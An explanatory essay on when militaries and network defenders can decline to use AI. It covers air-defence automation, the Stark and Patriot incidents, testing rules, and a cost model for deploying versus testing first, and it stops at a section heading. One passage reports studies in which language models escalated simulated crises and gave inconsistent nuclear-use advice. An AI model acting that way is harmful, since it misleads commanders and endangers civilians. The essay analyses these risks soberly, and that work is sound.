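# Safety standards for AI when militaries and defenders cannot decline to use it

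## What it means to decline a use of AI

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule about how much risk of harm is acceptable and who may accept it. Most such rules assume, usually without stating it, that an organisation can keep a system it doubts out of use until the system improves. Armed forces and the people who defend computer networks may face an opponent who makes waiting harmful, so that they must choose between using an imperfect system and suffering a worse loss. Declining a use of AI means leaving an AI system out of a task, whether by refusing the task, doing it another way or waiting. Adversarial pressure is the extent to which an opponent's actions, or expected actions, increase the losses from declining.

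A bank can decline to use AI in lending at little cost. If it suspects a fault in its loan-scoring model, it can have staff make the loan decisions instead, though some good customers go elsewhere and the bank loses some profit. Regulators treat such a pause as normal. Under the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the US Federal Reserve issued with two other regulators, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, by checking whether it performs as expected and where its limits lie. An urgent business need can justify earlier use, in which case the regulators suggest limiting the model's role or monitoring it more closely. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. One of the other regulators, the OCC, promised a request for information covering both in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks that wait probably do so more because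 waiting costs little than because of this guidance.

A warship under missile attack is in a different position. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) says the Navy created this kind of weapon to respond automatically, faster than humans can react. Phalanx predates modern AI, but in automatic mode it is an autonomous weapon because, once someone activates it, it selects and engages targets without further human action. The *Stark*'s Phalanx was only in standby mode. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the launch of the first missile at 21:07 and the hit at 21:09.

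The crew kept the gun off automatic because it might otherwise shoot at low-flying aircraft with no hostile purpose, Captain Glenn Brindel explained in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that, under the rules then in force, Brindel would have been derelict to choose automatic. Automatic mode might not have saved anyone, because the missiles may have come in along the edge of the gun's blind zone, and the crew would also have had to turn the ship. The *Stark* survived because its crew put out the fires. A later case favours automation. In *Last line of defense*, RTX, the gun's manufacturer, credits a Phalanx with stopping a Houthi cruise missile seconds before it reached USS *Gravely*, which had more than 300 sailors aboard. The bank loses some income by declining, but a ship's crew can lose their lives, and perhaps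 the ship, within two minutes.

### Four ways to decline

Someone who argues that a military cannot decline AI may mean any of four ways of declining. The military could refuse the task altogether, do it without AI by using people or simpler equipment, wait until the system improves, or use the system in a narrower role. One such role is decision support, in which the system proposes or ranks options for a person to approve.

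All four options are open to the bank, which can stop offering one kind of loan, pass the applications to staff, hold the model back until it is fixed, or have the model sort applications for a person to decide. Financial firms already favour narrow roles for AI. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported fully autonomous decisions in only 2% of their AI uses. They rated 62% of uses as low in materiality (roughly, importance to the business) and 16% as high.

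On the *Stark*, the options stopped being available at different times. Only Washington could have refused the task, by keeping the frigate out of the Gulf, and it had already sent the ship there. Waiting seemed harmless for most of the evening because Iraqi jets passed American warships every day, but it became deadly once the first missile was launched.

Defences that did not rely on automation remained available for longer. The ship had launchers for chaff, radar-reflecting material that can draw a missile away, and the U.S. Naval Institute judged that chaff could have worked even if the crew had fired it very late. The officer on watch could also have challenged the jet by radio when an operator first asked to, about six minutes before the hit. Three days earlier, the destroyer *Coontz* had responded to an Iraqi jet by challenging it by radio, turning to bring its weapons to bear, loading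 a missile on the launcher and arming its chaff. That jet never turned toward the ship, but its pilot may not have intended to attack. The episode is therefore weak evidence that these measures stop an attack, though it shows that a prepared crew had a way to respond. Standby mode gave the gun a narrower role. Its sensors began to search for targets, but there is no sign that they detected the missiles.

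The attack therefore removed the option of waiting, but a well-prepared crew still had other defences. This matters for any argument from urgency, because a force that cannot wait for a better system may still be able to withhold full control from the one it has.

### Why companies decline more easily

Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, attributes the difference between commercial and military users partly to incentives. Companies with healthy profits hesitate to replace methods that work, and legal liability makes them more cautious. A doctor, for example, can be liable for harm that traces back to an AI output outside standard practice. Commanders plan against an enemy, and even a small advantage in speed or precision is valuable in war. When companies are uncertain about what AI can do, they hold back, whereas militaries prepare for the worst case, in which the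 other side already has the advantage.

Banks have rivals, as militaries do, so their incentives differ in degree. The Federal Reserve and its partners call continued use of models essential to banks' competitiveness. But a bank that falls behind usually loses customers over months or years and can often buy similar software later, while a state that loses a war may not get another chance.

Sullivan adds two differences that depend much less on the enemy. A company generally bears the consequences of its own failed AI, through lawsuits and lost reputation, whereas taxpayers, soldiers and civilians bear most of them when a military system fails. In 2025 the Pentagon could afford to sign separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, knowing that some of the money might produce nothing useful. Outsiders also catch commercial errors more easily. A judge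 notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, while secrecy and the confusion of battle can hide a targeting system's errors.

Both of these would make a military decline uses of AI less often even without pressure from an opponent. So the speed at which armed forces adopt AI is, on its own, poor evidence that they had no choice.

### Rules that need "not yet" as an answer

Wherever people control a dangerous technology, they use a few other measures alongside safety standards. One military safety standard is MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's rule for system safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites it for its thresholds of acceptable risk.

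- An *evaluation threshold* is a test result that a system must reach, or a danger sign that it must not show, before anyone uses it. A model that identifies vehicles might have to tell army trucks from civilian ones in 98 of 100 test images.
- *Operational testing* is testing by ordinary users in conditions close to those of real use, such as a regular crew firing a new gun at target drones at sea.
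- *Staged deployment* is release in steps, from few users or low stakes to many users or high stakes, with a check between steps. An army might give a new drone to one battalion before it equips a division.
- A *waiver* is formal permission to skip a requirement in a given case. An official might let a unit take a new radio into the field before the cold-weather tests have finished.

Congress has written some of this into law. *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the United States Code defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. Under a later section of the Code, computer simulation alone does not satisfy the requirement. A major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, a small first run, until the initial testing is complete and the Pentagon's director of operational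 testing has reported on it to Congress.

Each of these instruments works only if someone can delay a system's use. When a system fails a test, the people in charge hold it back, engineers repair it, and the user carries on as before. AI companies' safety frameworks work the same way. This assumes that the user can tolerate carrying on as before. The bank can, but a ship's crew in range of enemy missiles remains in danger while the engineers work. Waivers also depend on the possibility of refusal. Officials grant them when they think a delay would be too harmful, but an official who could never refuse one would in effect have abolished the requirement.

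The testing law holds back large-scale production of a major weapon but does not forbid its use, which leaves room for the military to use it in a war. Lawmakers added a clause in 2006 that covers cases where the Pentagon decides to put such a weapon into operation before the production decision. The director must still report on the tests as soon as practicable afterwards, but the Pentagon does not have to wait for the report before using the weapon.

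An AI system that passes its tests may still have to be withdrawn later. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, argues that testers should ask whether a specific system performs lawfully in a specific context. In one of Callahan's examples, a surveillance model watches a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Testers would need thousands of such ambiguous scenes, and would have to repeat the work as opponents changed their tactics. Callahan works for Scale AI, which builds evaluations of AI models, and so has an interest in more testing, but the point about context does not depend on that. If testing has to continue after fielding, somebody also needs the power to withdraw a system that soldiers already rely on, which may be harder than holding back a new one.

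### Who is in a position to decline

In the United States, a military service states a need, a programme office hires companies to develop and build equipment to meet it, and a designated official approves the moves into development, production and fielding (delivery to the units that will use it). The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, while the target for a faster route is five. The target for urgent acquisition, a shortened procedure for the needs of a current or imminent conflict, is less than two years.

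The urgent procedure makes the risk of declining a formal part of the decision. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025), which reprints the Pentagon-wide rule, planners weigh the risk to the requesting commander if no effective solution arrives in time. The designated official may then accept known deficiencies, including safety deficiencies, before deployment. If the full system would take more than two years, officials consider a partial or interim one and may develop the full version alongside it.

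The state has the widest choice. A government can decline a whole class of weapons, or keep its forces out of a mission that would require them. It can also deny that choice to everyone below it. Sullivan quotes a Pentagon AI strategy under which exercises that fail to "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities" face a review of their resources. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required new AI models to be deployed within about a month. A unit under such orders cannot easily decline, but the immediate pressure comes from its own superiors. The orders do not show whether an opponent has actually made the consequences of declining worse.

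A commander chooses within the state's limits, as Brindel did when the crew kept the Phalanx in manual mode. An operator has less authority and often only seconds to act, yet can decline in ways that no senior official has approved. On the *Stark*, the main operator of the equipment that detected enemy radar signals had switched off the audible missile alarm, later explaining that it went off too easily and distracted from other work. Neither that operator nor the second one saw a missile warning on the screen. The U.S. Naval Institute could not establish whether the equipment had detected the missiles, so the silenced alarm may have made no difference. Still, false alarms can wear operators out until they stop using a device that every responsible office has approved.

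The company that makes an AI system can refuse to sell it or can attach conditions of varying strength. Fudan University, citing press reports, describes an April 2026 agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

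On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because of the usage restrictions the company had placed on its military contract. Less than 24 hours later, Sullivan notes, the US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), as it began operations in Iran. A supplier's refusal does not by itself stop the military from using AI, because the armed forces may keep using what they already have or turn to a competitor.

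A network defender is the person or team that protects an organisation's computers. Defenders work for hospitals and banks as well as armies, so organisations that never chose to enter a conflict also face adversaries. Defenders cannot refuse the task while the network is running, because attackers choose when to attack. They may still be able to take a system offline, check alerts by hand, or let AI flag intrusions but not act on them. The drawbacks of each option depend largely on how fast the attacker moves.

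## The argument that refusal is impossible, premise by premise

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US president and Congress, stated the argument bluntly in 2021. To defend without AI against opponents who use it at machine speed, the commission wrote in its *Final Report Executive Summary*, is "an invitation to disaster". People would be too slow to stop AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks unless they had AI to help them. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

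1. The adversary uses AI for this task, or soon will.
2. AI gives the adversary a real advantage.
3. No other defence will be ready in time.
4. Declining costs more than the system's failures would.
5. So the military must deploy the system now.

The fifth statement does not follow from the first four, even if they are true. They show that the military should not decline the system permanently, but they leave open whether it should spend a month testing the system first. To conclude that the military must act "now", one must add the premise that a delay for testing would also do too much harm.

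The NSCAI did not add this. NSCAI's *The Final Report* has a chapter on fielding AI with "justified confidence", including through testing. The commission opposed a treaty against autonomous weapons because it expected Russia and China to make empty promises, but the weapons it defended were "properly designed and tested", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*.

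### What the adversary has, and what it gains

China's military clearly wants AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, covering command, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. Such requests show what an army hopes to buy, which may be years ahead of what its units can use. The PLA's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026).

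CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the study of the requests, had earlier drawn on 59 articles by Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics. The writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it, but they also described obstacles to developing and deploying it. The articles date from 2020 to 2022, so some of those obstacles may no longer exist, though outsiders cannot easily check. The real gap between the two countries may be smaller or larger than it appears in public comparisons, according to a comment quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

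All this concerns China's armed forces in general, but the argument requires evidence about a particular task. An opponent's use of AI to order spare parts, for example, does not make it dangerous to delay using AI in missile defence. An opponent can also create the pressure without AI. The Exocet missiles that hit the *Stark* had no AI in the modern sense, and they still left the crew only about two minutes to respond.

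The premise that AI gives a real advantage is harder to settle, because armies have often expected more from a new technology than it delivered. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that a single laser-guided bomb could destroy a target. Abou-Elias and Hartung recall in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that Congress's auditors found the air campaign had used, on average, 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for every target destroyed. AI can also fail in ways that cost an opponent almost nothing to exploit. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, describes a test in which marines hid inside a cardboard box and advanced on an autonomous weapon, whose sensors did not detect them.

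These examples are reasons to distrust sales claims, but they do not show that AI gives no advantage. The evidence from American use is mixed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven, a targeting platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran campaign. That speed is an advantage only if the targets are the right ones, and in Army evaluations in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. AI models have improved greatly since then, but nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has closed.

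### Whether another defence would do

A defender does not have to match the adversary's technology. During the Vietnam War, General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, thought new electronic surveillance and targeting might change warfare as much as the tank had. Abou-Elias and Hartung note that the Viet Cong developed fairly simple countermeasures, and that the electronics did not change the course of the war.

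The NSCAI chose tasks where this kind of answer is least likely to work. Nobody can inspect a hundred incoming drones one by one in the time available. The claim that no other defence exists is much weaker for work that takes hours or days, such as planning the next day's operations, because a commander can add staff or accept a slower pace.

Whether the claim is true also depends on the period it covers. A navy cannot train crews or buy decoys in the last two minutes before a missile hits, but it can do both in the year before. Officials who neglected the alternatives for years may truthfully report that none is ready. That may justify using AI in the emergency, but it is a poor reason to leave the alternatives undeveloped before the next one.

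### When declining costs more than failure

The fourth premise compares two losses, and a short formula shows what it requires. Let L0 be the yearly loss without AI, using the best other defence, and let L1 be the yearly loss with an AI system that works. Let p be the probability that the system fails during the year, and F the extra loss if it does. The losses can be in lives, ships or money, provided that all of them use the same unit. Deploying costs L1 + pF on average, so it is better than declining when

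L1 + pF < L0.

The break-even failure rate, at which the two choices cost the same, is

p* = (L0 − L1) / F.

Adversarial pressure can justify a looser standard. If L1 = 4 and F = 60, L0 might be 4.6 against a weak adversary. A working system then saves 0.6 a year, and p* is 0.6/60, or 1%. If the adversary grows stronger and raises L0 to 10, p* rises to 6/60, or 10%. A system with an 8% chance of failure becomes acceptable, even though the system itself hasn't changed. An official who still insists on 1% accepts losses that the system would probably have prevented.

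The adversary that makes AI more necessary can also make a particular AI system less fit to use by attacking it. General-purpose AI is vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, as Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) points out. If an intruder could make a failure worse, raising F from 60 to 80, the break-even rate would fall from 10% to 7.5%, and the system with an 8% chance of failure would no longer qualify. If the adversary instead learned to deceive the system and raised p to 12%, the expected loss would be 11.2 a year from deploying it, compared with 10 from declining.

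The answer also depends on whose losses planners count. If they leave out harm to civilians and put F at 30 instead of 60, p* doubles to 20%. They can make the opposite mistake by treating the human alternative as harmless and leaving its errors, such as misidentification, out of L0. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

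In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute reject judging AI by human performance, because AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human error. They would hold AI to fixed limits, as engineers do for other dangerous systems. On one such scale, the safety integrity level, the lowest level allows a system to fail on 1% to 10% of the occasions when it has to act, and the highest allows 0.001% to 0.01%. A break-even rate of 10% would be at the upper limit of the lowest level, though the comparison is rough because p counts failures per year, not per occasion.

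Their objection is strong where the formula relies on averages, because different people tend to make different mistakes, while one flawed model can repeat the same mistake everywhere it runs. F may then be far larger than anyone estimated. The objection is weaker against making comparisons at all, because when declining also leads to deaths, anyone who sets a limit without counting those deaths is still making a choice about them.

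### What a month of testing costs

Suppose L0 is 10 and the untested system has an 8% chance of failure. Deploying it at once gives an expected loss of 4 + 0.08 × 60, or 8.8 for the year. The military could instead test for one month, during which engineers repair enough faults to cut the chance of failure to 4%. The expected loss is 10/12, or about 0.8, for the month without AI. For the other eleven months it is 11/12 × (4 + 0.04 × 60), or about 5.9, which brings the year's total to about 6.7.

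| Choice when L0 = 10 | Expected loss over the year |
|---|---|
| Decline all year | 10 |
| Deploy at once, p = 8% | 8.8 |
| Test for one month, then deploy, p = 4% | about 6.7 |

With these numbers, declining altogether is the worst choice, as the argument from necessity claims, but waiting a month to test the system is better than deploying it now. Deploying is better than declining once L0 exceeds 8.8, but skipping the test makes sense only if the adversary raises L0 above about 35. Someone who shows only that the military needs the system may therefore have shown just a quarter of the pressure needed to justify fielding it untested.

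A test can be worthwhile even if nobody repairs anything. Officials might say 8% because they think the true figure is equally likely to be 2% or 14%. If they can learn which by testing for a month, they can deploy the system if the figure is 2% and decline it if it is 14%. The expected loss for the year, including the month of waiting, is then 7.8, still less than 8.8.

Waiting for a better system has no advantage in a short war, because the system has too little time to make up for the delay. If the danger is spread evenly over time, a month of testing is worthwhile here only if the war lasts more than six weeks. The strikes on Iran, which Kane and Chaudhry count over 38 days, would have ended too soon for the testing to help. But the United States started that campaign, so it could have tested beforehand. A defender who does not choose when a war starts has a better excuse for not having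 finished testing.

An imminent attack has a similar effect. If more than two-thirds of the year's danger falls in the month set aside for testing, deploying at once is better than testing first. If all of it falls in that month, waiting for the tests to finish has the same result as declining to use the system.

Testers may also learn little from the test. A month of testing that leaves p at 8% raises the year's loss only from 8.8 to 8.9 when L0 is 10, but to about 9.7 when L0 is 20. Learning little is a serious worry with AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps and may keep a memory and choose their own tools. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which are weaker for agents. For example, an agent that has stored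 new memories since its test is not quite the system that was tested. Richard and colleagues still think that tests can support narrow claims, such as how an agent behaves within a tightly bounded mission, but that other evidence has to come from monitoring it in service. This favours a limited first use over a long wait or a full release.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that persistent conflict makes delay more harmful and could lead armed forces to accept less controllable AI. They add that this effect is highly conditional, since militaries also want weapons that behave predictably. Militaries have a further reason to be patient in a long war, because one month of testing improves many months of use.

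Testing also delays a system only if the system would otherwise be in use. Kane and Chaudhry report that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. A month of performance tests run during that process adds no delay. Kane and Chaudhry want provisional security approvals to become normal for AI models that change every few months, but they would keep an independent check of performance. If their proposal succeeds, testing will account for a larger share of the remaining delay, and officials will feel more pressure to cut testing.

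### The case for moving faster

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Radha Iyengar Plumb, who ran the Pentagon's central AI office, think Washington underrates the danger of moving slowly. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025), they argue that the contest with China depends on which military uses AI widely. They call the supposed conflict between fast adoption and responsible use "a false dichotomy", because the Pentagon already has human oversight and accountability rules to prevent catastrophes. They think treating proven tools as research projects wastes time that China will use.

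Plumb and Horowitz's main example is a programme to connect the data in military operations centres, where soldiers worked directly with engineers. It reached a minimum usable version in 18 months and went into use worldwide six months later. They also point to contract drafting, which AI can reduce from weeks to hours. Plumb has a stake in the dispute, since the article criticises the demotion of her former office, but both examples are reasonable. A bad draft contract usually does little harm, so F is small and the break-even rate is high whatever China does. Plumb and Horowitz describe the tools used in the operations centres as validated. The examples support spreading tested tools faster, but provide little evidence about untested ones.

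Others on this side attach similar conditions. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, warned in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that the United States could lose its military superiority unless the Pentagon sped up its adoption of AI, but specified "responsible AI". Horowitz and Kahn say in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that militaries want to learn to use AI safely and effectively. The two also worry that states are deploying it under haphazard policies or none.

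A separate claim is that critics exaggerate the dangers. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, also published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Panter calls some safety claims "overblown" and gives the example of studies in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, escalate simulated crises. In the best known, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models play eight invented countries for 14 days. All five models tended to escalate, in rare cases to nuclear strikes.

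In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Telling it to reflect on de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and no country then used nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random cut the score by up to 48%. The study did not measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their aims, which a commander would want to know.

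Newer evidence supports Panter on one point and the critics on another. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight frontier models. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. When asked each crisis question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. The study had no human answers for comparison, and it used the most random setting that Elbaum and Panter had tried.

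The fear that models will readily launch nuclear weapons therefore looks exaggerated, but inconsistent advice is still a problem. Urgent language can make it worse. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike, three models chose nuclear threats or use more often, one of them by 8 percentage points. Elbaum and Panter's own result is also a good reason to test first, since a brief experiment led them to an easy change that cut escalation by more than half.

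### The case that urgency weakens security

Khlaaf and West think that the appeal to national security defeats its own purpose. Governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, so AI companies have filled the gap with general tests of what their models can do. Talk of an arms race then serves as an excuse for not testing the models on the military tasks they will perform. Armed forces end up with systems that fail unpredictably and give intruders new ways in, partly because commercial and military versions of a model are not properly separated. An adversary could tamper with the data or the model, and so benefit from the rush to stay ahead of it.

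They find a precedent in the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found modern risk analysis. During the nuclear arms race, Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. The example shows that a country can keep explicit safety limits while it competes with a dangerous rival. It is less helpful on weapons, because delaying a power station did not leave anyone open to Soviet attack.

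Khlaaf and West argue persuasively that haste can raise both p and F. They say much less about L0, what a defender loses by waiting. They call the arms race "purported" and doubt that AI has shown clear military success, but they do not estimate that loss, which is the main consideration for a ship under missile attack.

Advocates of speed and advocates of caution are closer on testing than their rhetoric suggests. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators avoid systems they do not trust, so a model that arrives quickly but without a record of its failures may go unused. An advocate of speed could accept that reason for testing. Panter criticizes alarmism but wants independent vetting of vendors' claims and deployment in phases. Plummer argues for caution but would use AI now in intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration. Plummer would let no system into the chain of decisions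 that leads to a strike until an independent team had tried to break it.

### Who judges, and what happens when the threat is overestimated

Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society's representatives should decide whether to accept it. Decisions about military AI are rarely divided this way. Estimates of L0 come largely from secret intelligence, which the public cannot check. For p, Kane and Chaudhry write, the Pentagon relies on benchmarks provided by vendors, who profit from a low figure. The people who would suffer most of F, including foreign civilians, usually have no say. In January 2026 the Pentagon settled the comparison for all its systems at once by telling staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend.

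If officials believe L0 is 10 when it is really 6, they will deploy the system with an 8% chance of failure, expecting to reduce losses by 1.2 a year, but will increase them by 2.8 instead. If they have also accepted a vendor's estimate of 8% when the true figure is 15%, deploying leads to losses of 13 a year, more than twice the 6 they would have lost by declining. A military that assumes the worst about its enemy and trusts its own equipment too much makes both errors, and both favor deployment.

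Underestimating the threat can be worse still. If L0 is really 30 and officials believe it is 6, declining the same system leaves them 21.2 a year worse off. Worst-case planning is right to guard against this error. But the risk of underestimation justifies spending on better intelligence, backup defences and early testing at least as much as it justifies rapid deployment, and those measures do less harm if the threat turns out to be small.

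In the 1950s the US Army expected tactical nuclear weapons to dominate the next war, so it replaced its regiments with five "atomic-ready" battle groups that could spread out and survive. The threat never came. The groups proved too small for prolonged fighting, and commanders could not direct units effectively from their scattered command posts. By Plummer's account, the change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for its actual missions.

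## Air defence: automation forced by the speed of attack

The claim that a military cannot refuse automation is strongest in air defence, where distance and speed limit the time to respond, whatever officials believe about the enemy. A sea-skimming missile stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first detect it is approximately 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and missile's heights in metres. For a radar 16 metres above the water and a missile at 4 metres, that is 4.1 × (4 + 2), or about 25 kilometres.

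Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to confirm a steady track, and the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second. The table applies these figures to one missile slightly slower than sound and one much faster than sound.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 83 s | 28 s |
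| From detection until the missile is 5 km away | 67 s | 22 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Less confirming the track | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a decision | 52 s | 7 s |

An alert officer has time to approve one shot in 52 seconds, but seven seconds is hardly enough to read a display. Even when the missiles are slower, one officer can deal with only five arriving at once if each approval takes 10 seconds. The officer could approve shots at the whole group together, but that is close to switching the system to automatic.

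A navy can gain some of this time by keeping a radar aircraft in the air. An aircraft that detects the missile at 50 kilometres adds 83 seconds against the slower missile and 28 against the faster one. The ship still needs a defence for when no aircraft is flying. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, exempts some supervised defences of this kind from its senior review.

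### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Engineers gave machines much of this decision decades before modern AI. Safeguard, which the US Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles, ran most of an engagement by itself once someone authorised it to start. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot and other Army air defences for more than 35 years, calls that a reasonable choice for a nuclear war at the edge of space.

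Patriot, which the Army fielded in January 1984, operates at lower altitudes, where objects are easier to confuse. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, which took its logic from Safeguard, it fires unless an operator stops it, and is therefore an autonomous weapon. Early studies that Hawley took part in found that the automatic mode handled ambiguous cases badly, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

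Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles changed that in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews could not control each step of such an engagement in time, so they switched to automatic. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a missed Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot system there had lost precision because its computer had run too long without a restart. Specialists had already written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for that long.

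According to Hawley, after that war the Army relied too readily on the automatic mode while it cut training and staffed the consoles with less experienced soldiers. He warned of trouble in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

### The shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

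Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on a Patriot crew's display then marked the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. The crew signalled the aircraft to identify itself as friend or foe (IFF) and received no reply. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

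The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The aircraft could have answered on a second, unencrypted IFF channel, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

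According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time as less than 10 seconds, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. American investigators found no negligence because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004), which means that the rules allowed the mistake.

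Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

Commanders had meanwhile left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a shot. On 2 April, two batteries near Karbala and their headquarters all believed they had detected the same incoming missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, according to the official summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to radar interference. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars close to one another could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

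The officer directing the battle at headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley thinks the officer meant only to prepare them, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found an American F/A-18 where the missile should have been, and the hit killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The official summary differs on one point, stating that headquarters ordered the launch. UPI (2003) reported that White had named avoiding Patriots as a top concern in his last email home.

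The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before such approval does, so in Hawley's view the order removed Patriot from combat. The coalition did decline automatic defence in the middle of a war, but only after most of the danger had passed, and it was lucky that no more missiles came.

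### One error in 20,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, a failure rate that would look excellent in most tests. At one per 1,000, it would have shot down 41. Yet those two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. An evaluation threshold for this kind of weapon therefore has to account for how many friendly aircraft will fly near it, and a crew's confidence in an alarm should depend on that number too.

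The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The two shootdowns killed three people, whereas a single Scud had killed 28 at Dhahran. Nobody can know where the nine missiles would have landed, but Patriot may well have saved more lives than it took, and leaving it out of the war would have been hard to justify.

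That comparison does not justify the way the Army used Patriot. The board found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had properly fixed it. It also found that air-defence units shared too little information, and that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. Fixing IFF or sharing more information would not have made Patriot worse at stopping missiles. Giving operators more control, which the board also wanted, could have made it worse if that slowed them down.

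### Why a watching operator is a weak check

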